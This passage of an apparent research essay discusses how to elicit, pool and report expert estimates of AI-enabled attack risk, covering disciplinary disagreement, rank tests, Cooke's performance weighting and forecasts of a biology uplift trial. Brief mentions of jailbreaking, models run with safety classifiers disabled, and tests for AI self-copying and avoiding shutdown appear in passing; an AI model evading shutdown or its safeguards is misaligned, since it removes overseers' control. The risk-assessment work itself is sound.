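Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University refereed the sea-level paper and recommended against publication unless Titus and Narayanan removed the pooled results. She objected to weighting and combining, even with unequal weights, as a way to deal with differences that further discussion could not resolve. In her view, analysts should weight models and parameter values, not people's opinions. She thought the two researchers should have held more rounds with the experts, then either chosen the distributions themselves or reported each reviewer's results separately.

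Titus and Narayanan conceded that their results depended on who was on the panel. Their main defence of combining the estimates was that separate results would leave this to readers, who would probably want to weight the experts equally anyway and would do it badly.

When a report gives each group's estimate separately, readers can correctly average the groups' means, but not their medians or the ends of their ranges. Suppose the domain scientists think the chance of a successful attack is between 0 and 2%, with every value in that range equally likely, and the machine learning experts think the same of the range from 10% to 30%. A cautious reader wants the value that the true chance has only a 5% probability of exceeding. That value is 1.9% for the domain scientists and 29% for the machine learning experts, and the reader averages them to about 15%. The correct figure for someone who trusts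 the groups equally is 28%.

The researchers also had some evidence of how people use several figures at once, from the years when planners had only low, medium and high projections. Agencies that adopted an explicit projection generally took the middle one, in effect giving it a probability of 100%. Some economists who needed probabilities made up their own, and their drafts gave the high projection anywhere from 5% to 25%. This evidence is the researchers' own account of their field, not an experiment, and the projections were scenarios rather than rival experts' estimates. Two clusters of estimates have no middle figure to settle on, so readers might instead pick whichever figure suits them. An AI company could cite the 1% and its critics the 20%.

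Some decisions seem to need one number. Titus and Narayanan say that when the time comes to write the cheque or build the dike, "a single number is required", and a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk is in much the same position. But they thought low and high projections were probably enough for choices about cutting emissions, which would not soon depend on whether a one-metre rise in sea level had a 1% or a 15% chance. Keith was writing about climate policy in general, while Titus and Narayanan were writing for people who build drains and value land, so their disagreement comes partly from their different audiences.

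Reporting estimates separately also multiplies the number of results. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on estimating how long patients live, says that giving decision makers each expert's distribution separately is sometimes reasonable, but that a single distribution is often necessary because the larger model has other uncertain choices and the number of scenarios becomes unmanageable. A risk model with three such choices, each with two options, already has eight versions. Running every version for each of the twelve panelists takes 96 runs, while running them for two disciplines takes only 16, which is a good reason to separate results by group and not by individual.

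People may also react differently to experts who contradict one another than to experts who agree on a wide range. A regulator who reads that one profession estimates 1% and another 20% might conclude that neither knows anything, but might simply plan for the upper end after reading that everybody puts the chance between 1% and 20%. According to the 2009 climate guidance, no one can tell how to frame a message about uncertainty without testing it, so a modeller should try a draft on some of its intended readers first.

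Sometimes, though, neither estimate is well founded enough to print. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predictions, especially where individual or social behaviour determines the outcome. The number of criminal groups that will attempt an attack is one such outcome. Showing 50 and 5 in adjacent columns may make both figures look better supported than they are.

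### Printing the combined figure as well

Most of these objections are to publishing separate figures without a combined one, and a modeller can publish both. The sea-level dispute ended in roughly this way. The journal's editor let Titus and Narayanan keep their pooled results on condition that they discussed the disagreement and put all the combinations of opinions in a separate section.

Readers who need a single number then get a properly calculated one. Anyone who would weight the groups differently can start from the separate figures. If the modeller also publishes the individual simulation runs, each labelled with its group, other people can apply their own weights without making the mistake about percentiles.

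Reporting each group's estimate separately also helps people who later use the estimates for other purposes. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* uses the term "textbook problem" for cases where analysts have to draw on judgements that experts gave for some other decision, or for none in particular, and notes that little has been written about it. For example, an insurer pricing a policy might want only the security specialists' answers on one step of a risk model built for a regulator, which it can't recover from a pooled total.

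Even when a report prints both the group estimates and the combined one, people may quote only the combined one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Working Group II* report, part of its third assessment, cited the sea-level study with a single range, a rise of 10 to 65 cm by 2100 with a probability of 80%. That is a fair summary of the pooled result, but a reader can't tell from it that one of the eight climate reviewers expected almost no warming. A modeller can make this less likely by putting the group figures in the same sentence or table as the combined one, so that anyone quoting it has to leave them out deliberately.

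### What a separate report has to contain

Two numbers without any background would be hardly more use than one. A reader needs the following to judge them:

- **The exact question.** The 2009 guidance reports that differences in how experts interpret a question can sometimes be a larger source of uncertainty than the technique used to draw out their probabilities. Two professions can easily attach different meanings to a phrase like "usable guidance", and the modeller should check for this before announcing a disagreement.
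- **The number of experts in each group.** This includes how many the organisers invited from each profession, how many accepted, and how many dropped out or were excluded.
- **How the modeller assigned experts to groups.** People who know both fields need a mention of their own, along with the results when they move from one group to the other.
- **A median, a mean and a range for each group,** at every step and for the whole chain. The median is robust to one odd answer, and the mean is the figure that readers can safely average.
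- **The reasons, with numbers attached.** The European Food Safety Authority's general guidance, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, lists recording the experts' reasoning among the steps that every method requires. Words alone won't do. Morgan describes what happened when members of a committee of EPA's scientific advisers put numbers on the word "likely". The lowest probability that they thought it could mean varied by four orders of magnitude from one member to another.
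- **The combined result under several rules.** For the invented panel, these would be the median and the linear and logarithmic pools, with equal weight per person and per discipline. If they all come out close together, the reader can stop worrying about the method.

Reporting estimates by discipline can reveal individual answers, which organisers often promise to keep anonymous. According to the 2009 guidance, organisers of most climate expert elicitations publish participants' names but don't link them to specific answers, which protects experts from pressure by their peers. If a panel has eight domain scientists and one machine learning expert, the machine learning estimate is that one person's answer, and readers could identify them from the list of names. The modeller should therefore tell experts before they answer that results will appear by discipline, and should recruit at least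 a few people from each.

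## Whether the disciplines really disagree as groups, and why

All four positions start from a panel whose answers divide by profession, as in the invented example. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether real panels divide this way. A direct comparison would require asking machine learning experts and domain scientists the same question about AI misuse and publishing each group's answers. The closest studies leave out one of the professions, publish only combined figures, or divide people by something other than their field.

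### Panels with one profession missing

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

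The top generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 knew only biosecurity and 8 knew only laboratory biology. The organisers recruited no group of machine learning experts, so nobody knows whether such experts would have answered differently.

In the institute's earlier tournament on threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022, the groups did differ widely. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and 14 of the experts specialized in biological risk. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports each group's estimate of the chance that pathogens would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The biological risk experts put it at 1.01%, which is 84 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012%.

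The same groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for specific routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The groups may also agree on how often attacks and leaks happen but not on how bad the worst ones would be.

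Even this gap is weak evidence of a split between professions. Only seven of the 14 biological risk experts completed the final survey, and eight of the 14 were graduate students. Superforecasters aren't a profession, and the tournament's write-up doesn't compare biologists with machine learning experts.

The evidence from cybersecurity has a similar gap. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers. When respondents considered a world in which AI had made it much easier to build the break-in tools that worms need, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose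 two- to fivefold. These medians combine all respondents, so they can't show whether the security experts and the forecasters differed.

Machine learning experts and domain scientists mostly answer different surveys. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, among other things, but there was no group of security specialists. In the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced this panel, a staff member explained that the institute tends to study risk in separate projects so that it can bring in people who know the risk model well. That is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it means that each profession mostly answers the questions nearest its own field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters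 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to forecast the result of a laboratory trial of AI assistance, but did not include a machine learning group.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* comes closer to the right mixture. Its 111 respondents include specialists in AI, cyber and nuclear policy, but all of them work in national security, and the AI specialists may think more like their colleagues than like researchers at AI companies.

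### A precedent from climate economics

In a survey published in 1994, the economist William Nordhaus asked nineteen experts from several fields how much economic damage global warming would do. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists.

Like the questions in AI risk models, this question about warming drew on more than one field. Natural scientists knew what warming might do to forests and coasts but had to guess how well farms and businesses would adapt, while economists, who knew more about adaptation, had to guess about the forests and coasts.

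The survey shows that respected people in different fields can disagree as widely as the invented panel does. It doesn't show how common such disagreements are, because it covered only nineteen people, spread over several fields, on a single subject. It also can't show which group was right, because the damage in question lay many decades ahead.

### A test for a split

Two groups' averages will almost always differ a little, so a modeller needs to know whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. One simple test uses only the order of the answers from lowest to highest.

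On the invented panel, the four machine learning experts gave the four highest of the twelve answers. If profession had nothing to do with the answers, any four of the twelve people would be equally likely to hold the top four places. The number of ways to choose four people from twelve is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 495

so chance alone would put the machine learning experts on top once in 495 panels. If the modeller would have been just as interested to find them at the bottom, the figure is two in 495, or about one in 248.

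Six experts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. If profession made no difference, all three experts from a given profession would give higher estimates than the other three in 1 panel in 20 by chance, or 1 in 10 if a split in either direction counts. A panel this small can't provide strong evidence of a split, and failing to find one doesn't mean that the professions agree.

In most real splits, the two groups' answers will overlap. The modeller then ranks the answers from 1 for the lowest to 12 for the highest, adds up the machine learning experts' ranks, and counts how many of the 495 possible groups of four would have a total at least as high. Suppose three of the machine learning experts give the three highest answers and the fourth gives the lowest. Their ranks add up to 34, and 53 of the 495 groups have a total at least that high. That is about one in nine, compared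 with one in 495 if the fourth expert had given the next highest answer.

The test assumes that the modeller sorted the experts into professions before seeing their answers, and that the experts answered before talking to each other. The modeller also has to allow for the number of questions. SaferAI's ransomware study had fifty sets of estimates in each round. If it had used three experts from each of two professions, and profession made no difference, chance would still have ranked all three experts from a given profession above the other three in two or three of the fifty. A modeller can avoid this problem by averaging each expert's rank over all the questions and running the test once.

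Because the test uses only the order of the answers, it can't distinguish a large gap from a trivial one. If four experts all said 11% and eight all said 10%, the test would also give one in 495. The modeller should therefore report the size of the gap, along with how much people within each profession differ.

Members of the same profession can disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of responses gathered by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, biosecurity experts disagreed about how far AI could lower the barriers to creating biological threats. On a real panel, this kind of disagreement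 might well hide any difference between the professions.

### Two groups that drifted apart

The two discussion groups in SaferAI's pilot show how a clean division can appear on a panel that nobody divided by profession. For each of the five hacking tasks, listed by how long the fastest human team took, the table gives the groups' average final estimates of the criminals' chance of creating malware:

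| Time for the fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The averages for the first two tasks include two people who have no published answers for later tasks. They appear to be the two whom the organisers excluded for misreading the question.

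On the 42-minute task, all four members of group A gave a higher first answer than any of the three members of group B. If the groups did not differ, this would happen by chance 1 time in 35. But each group had already discussed the easiest task separately, so the answers were no longer independent.

Before the experts discussed the easiest task, their answers did not divide so neatly. Group A's were between 27% and 35%, and group B's were 25%, 25.5% and 75%. The person who said 75%, apparently one of the two who misread the question, came down to 30% after the discussion. Without that person, group B's answers were already all slightly below group A's, which would happen by chance one time in 15. So the groups may have differed a little from the beginning, but most of the later gap opened up while they were talking separately. Murray and colleagues attribute the divergence to each group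 settling on its own line of reasoning. On the hardest task, one member of group B said the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether the challenge was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)*, participants in the 2022 tournament first made their own forecasts and then discussed them with people of the same type, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Any difference between the groups after that stage could partly reflect members persuading one another. If the organisers had instead put machine learning experts in one group and security specialists in the other, the results would have looked like strong evidence of a disciplinary split, even if the discussions had caused part of it.

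Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used the pilot to judge panels of simulated experts. They calculated that the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average across the five tasks, while a panel simulated by the language model GPT-5.1 differed from group A by only 5.0 points. As they note, the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other, but this is a weak test because the human panels were two halves of one workshop whose estimates had diverged during separate discussions.

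Lorenz and Fritz's paper also gives a reason not to use simulated experts in place of a missing profession. Their simulated panel had five security personas with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and an AI security researcher. When they replaced these with five identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by only 3.0 points on average for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. If the stated profession barely affects a model's answer, a model playing both a virologist and a machine learning researcher would probably show little disagreement between them, even if real ones disagree.

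### Four causes of a gap

When a real split exists, the right response depends on its cause. The groups may have answered different questions. Suppose the machine learning experts on the invented panel took "success" to mean that the attacker produces a working weapon, while the domain scientists took it to mean that the weapon also causes mass casualties. If 5% of working weapons would cause mass casualties, the 20% and 1% estimates can both be correct, because 20% × 5% = 1%. Their average, 10.5%, would be wrong for both questions.

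The pilot had milder versions of this problem. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making slightly different assumptions. The remedy is to ask each expert to restate the question in their own words, then settle the differences and collect the answers again.

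Unstated assumptions about policy can have the same effect. In the institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Two people who agree about biology and AI could therefore differ by a factor of three just because one assumes that governments and companies will act. Williams says the 2022 tournament left forecasters to make their own assumptions about such policies, and suggests asking for estimates under each policy instead.

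Other gaps come from what each profession knows. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full version of the 2025 study, the median respondent thought that AI wouldn't match the top team of virologists on a test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the team as of April 2025.

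A biologist and a machine learning expert who agree about everything except AI's progress could still give estimates that differ fivefold. The biologist might think the milestone is years away and give the experts' median estimate of 0.3%, while the machine learning expert knows that AI has already reached it and gives the experts' figure for that case, 1.5%. A short briefing might close the gap, though perhaps not completely, since a biologist who learned that AI had passed the test so early could reasonably decide that the test was less meaningful than they had thought.

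The generalist forecasters also expected these capabilities later than they arrived, so biologists weren't the only ones who made this mistake. Nobody knows how machine learning experts would have done. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* does report that the scientific and policy communities don't fully understand how capable the most advanced AI models are. Machine learning experts also have gaps in their knowledge, such as how much hands-on skill a beginner needs in a laboratory.

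People with the same question and evidence can still start from different assumptions. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament often began with a base rate, the frequency of similar past events. Williams reports that they disagreed about how far back to look and whether to include attempted and suspected uses of biological weapons or only confirmed, successful ones. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. Including attempts gives a base rate well above zero. A better briefing on AI wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it is about which past events to count.

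Lastly, the people who join a panel may not be typical of their profession. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which could push some estimates in the other direction. The tournament's organisers told a reader that they had recruited some experts through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, and through organisations that study such risks. They expect their biological risk experts to be more worried than the people at a typical health security conference.

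For example, suppose half of machine learning researchers put the chance of a successful attack at 20% and half at 1%, but the worried half are four times as likely to accept an invitation. Then 80% of those who accept will say 20%, and a panel of four will all say 20% about 41% of the time. If such a panel is compared with eight domain scientists who all say 1%, the test will show a perfect split between the professions, even though half of all machine learning researchers agree with the domain scientists. Organisers can check for this by asking people who decline the full study a single question and comparing their answers with the panel's.

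### When each group has evidence the other lacks

If the modeller has ruled out misreadings and self-selection, and the two groups differ because each has seen evidence that the other hasn't, averaging their estimates is usually wrong. Each estimate reflects only part of the evidence, so the modeller should combine the evidence instead.

This is easiest in odds, since evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor, as the laboratory result did on the invented panel. If both groups started from the same odds, then

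odds of group 1 = starting odds × factor 1

odds of group 2 = starting odds × factor 2

Someone who had seen all the evidence would multiply the starting odds by both factors. Multiplying the two groups' odds together does this but counts the starting odds twice, so the modeller divides by them once:

combined odds = (odds of group 1 × odds of group 2) / starting odds

Suppose both groups on the invented panel started from a probability of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24 (0.0417). The machine learning experts' evidence raised their odds by a factor of 6, to 0.25, and the domain scientists' evidence lowered theirs by a factor of about 4.1, to 0.0101. The combined odds are 0.25 × 0.0101 / 0.0417 = 0.061, or a probability of 5.7%.

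The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, even though the groups' answers are always 20% and 1%:

| Starting estimate of both groups | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 4% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25% |

If both groups started from 1%, the domain scientists' evidence didn't change their estimate, so the combined estimate is the machine learning experts' 20%. If both started from 20%, the machine learning experts' evidence added nothing, and the combined estimate is 1%. If both started from 0.1%, both groups' evidence pointed towards success, and together it makes success far more likely than either group believes, which no average of 20% and 1% could do. This method gives the same 4.8% as the equal-share logarithmic pool only if both groups started from 4.8%, in which case their evidence exactly cancels out.

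The formula requires that, once we know whether the attack would succeed, one group's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's. Evidence that both groups have seen belongs in the starting odds. Suppose both groups began at 1%, then read about the same trial, which quadrupled their odds and raised their estimates to 3.9%. Starting from 3.9% gives a combined estimate of 5.9%, whereas starting from 1% counts the trial twice and gives 20%.

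SaferAI's pilot illustrates the danger, because everyone in it started from the same baseline of 25%. On the hardest task, group A averaged 71.7% and group B 38%. If the groups had seen separate evidence, the formula would combine these into 82%, higher than either, because both groups had moved up from 25%. But they had read the same descriptions of the same tasks and differed mainly in how they interpreted them, so a figure between 38% and 71.7% is much more reasonable.

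Machine learning experts and domain scientists are more likely to have separate evidence, since one group has watched AI systems work and the other has watched people work in laboratories or break into networks. But combining their views still requires a starting estimate. The organisers could ask both groups for one based only on a shared briefing, before they draw on their own work. If the groups disagree even then, there is no common starting estimate to divide by. The modeller could instead choose and publish a starting estimate, ask each group how strongly its own evidence points towards or away from success, and apply both factors to that estimate.

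### Whether discussion closes the gap

If groups disagree because of misreadings or different information, talking should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The question was not specifically about misuse. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, while the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

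For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptical estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned median was still about 167 times the sceptical one, compared with 250 times at the start. Some of the movement did not come from the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

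Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The gap also doesn't come mainly from different expectations about the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

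The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The two groups disagreed much less when asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

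This is a discouraging sign for using a two-hour workshop to reconcile biologists and programmers, but the case was unusually hard. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community had referred the group concerned about AI. The question also covered humanity's fate over most of a century. Whether a beginner can follow a protocol with a chatbot's help is a much narrower question, and more of the disagreement about it is probably factual.

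Two other results are more encouraging, although neither isolates the effect of discussion. In the 2022 tournament, the groups ended up fairly close on routes to disaster that they had discussed, but far apart on extinction from pathogens, which the organisers had kept out of the discussions for fear of spreading dangerous information. These were different questions, though, and the groups might have differed on extinction anyway. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also moved closer together on the risk of an outbreak after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts, but the result alone may have caused this.

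### Agreement without persuasion

Estimates can also converge for bad reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish normative influence, where people defer to their social or intellectual peers, from informational influence, where people change their minds because a peer's opinion suggests new facts have come to light. In their study, both groups thought a future change of mind among their peers would be very informative. The researchers think informational influence more likely explains this, but say they can't yet separate the two.

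In SaferAI's pilot, five minutes of discussion narrowed group A's answers on the easiest task from 27–35% to 28–29%. The group may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or its members may have settled on a common figure because it was awkward to stand out. The final numbers would look the same either way.

Suppose the invented panel holds a discussion, and the four machine learning experts drop from 20% to 1%. If they changed their estimates because a virologist explained where beginners fail, 1% is the better estimate. But if they gave way because the other eight panelists disagreed, the panel has lost its only warning of a higher risk. Either way, the third of the pooled distribution that was at 20% is gone, so the published risk is lower and appears more certain.

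SaferAI's elicitation method offers some protection, because its discussions are meant to clarify ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. A Delphi process, in which experts see one another's answers and reasons anonymously over several rounds, makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. Mixing the professions in each discussion group would avoid the kind of drift that occurred in the pilot, but it would expose the smaller profession to more pressure from the larger one.

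The modeller should also ask everyone who changes their estimate which fact or argument changed it. Machine learning experts who can name the laboratory step they had underestimated have probably learned something, and their second answers are better. If they can't say what changed their estimates, the modeller should run the risk model on both sets of answers and publish both results.

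## Whether past accuracy can tell us whom to believe

If the two professions still disagree after discussion, a modeller could give more weight to the one with the better record of accuracy. If neither has a record on AI-enabled attacks, the modeller has to test the experts on other questions and hope that those who do well on them also judge the risk of attacks well.

### The classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by their accuracy is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing in the 1980s. It uses calibration questions, which experts answer without knowing the true answers. The organisers either know these already or will learn them later. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which 48 experts estimated how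 many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200.

For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these intervals, from lowest to highest, on about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of questions.

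Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures how far the results depart from those percentages. For N calibration questions, the measure is

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the percentage expected in interval i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that landed there. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable, here with three degrees of freedom, is at least as large as r. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that an expert whose ranges were exactly right would do this badly through bad luck.

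The score falls very fast as experts become overconfident. With ten questions, the best possible result is one true answer below the expert's range, one above it and four in each middle interval, which scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain only two of the ten true answers, with four below and four above, scores about 0.000005.

An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes a scale that covers everybody's answers and the truth, with a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the share of the scale that interval i covers, the expert's informativeness is

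I = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the range therefore roughly doubles the score.

An expert's performance weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and informativeness scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy. The cut-off ensures that an expert's best strategy in the long run is to state what they really believe.

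Suppose three members of the invented panel answer ten calibration questions, and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, machine learning, estimates 20% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 64% |
| B, domain scientist, estimates 1% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 36% |
| C, domain scientist, estimates 1% | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 0 |

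Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but misses half the answers, so C gets no weight. The linear pool is then about 13%, compared with 7.3% if the three experts had equal weight.

These weights are sensitive to single answers. If one more of B's ranges had contained the true answer, B's accuracy would have matched A's and the pooled estimate would have been 8.7%. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but he defends the number as a compromise because more questions would burden the experts and the differences in most panels are large.

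Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On a panel drawn from two professions, this could leave one profession with no weight. Cooke replies that the experts who lose their weight are not rejected, because the few who keep it already capture what the others contributed. That is harder to accept when the others have a different account of how an attack would unfold.

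A variation sets the weights separately for each question, using each expert's informativeness on that question alone. A virologist who gives a wide range for a question about AI then has less influence on it, and nobody has to decide which steps belong to which profession. But this works only if experts recognize when they know too little about a question, and Cooke reports only anecdotal evidence that training helps them do so.

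### How performance weights compare with equal weights

Experts differ a great deal in accuracy. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies, with 530 experts answering 580 calibration questions, and about three quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level. To check whether the differences between experts were due to luck, the researchers randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the reshuffled panels' averages in two or three studies, but this happened in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

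It is less clear that weighting people by their past accuracy improves the forecast. Cooke found that performance weights had a better combined score (accuracy times informativeness) than equal weights in 53 of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021. But that comparison uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favors performance weights. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest, so they set the weights on some calibration questions and test them on the rest.

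Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, recount a dispute over these tests. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40.

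Cooke argues that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pooled chance of the missing tail drops to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32% in the same way. Over all ten tosses, the pool assigns the results a probability about a hundred times lower than equal weights would.

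Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in a later paper. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 of 49 studies would be about 2 in 10 million. Cooke is an author of both papers, but the studies' data are public.

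Performance weights scored better than equal weights because they produced narrower uncertainty ranges. In the 49 studies, their average statistical accuracy on unseen questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly accurate assessor. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy modest and more than offset by the extra informativeness, but a regulator worried about the upper tail of a risk estimate might disagree.

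Much of the benefit also comes from pooling the experts' full distributions, as SaferAI did in its ransomware study, instead of averaging their medians. When the researchers compared single best estimates, averaging medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of performance weights and 1.46 times that of an equal-weight pool of the full distributions. Performance weights therefore reduced the equal-weight pool's error by only about 12%. Wilson and colleagues' hierarchical model also did about as well as performance weights on 45 past studies.

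The results varied a lot between studies. Performance weights helped most on panels with at least one very accurate expert. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which set the analyst used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing validates the method and not any particular set of weights. They also note that if experts differ because of something particular to the calibration questions, the results might not carry over to the questions of interest.

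### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The most direct test so far of experts' accuracy on AI misuse comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human help. The main test combined three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

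Five of the 76 participants (6.6%) with only the internet completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 (5.2%) who also had AI. So few people finished that this difference means very little. The AI group did better on several intermediate measures, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

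Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table also gives the rates that the trial team assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
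| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups' medians were too high. The virologists, who know the most about this kind of laboratory work, were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

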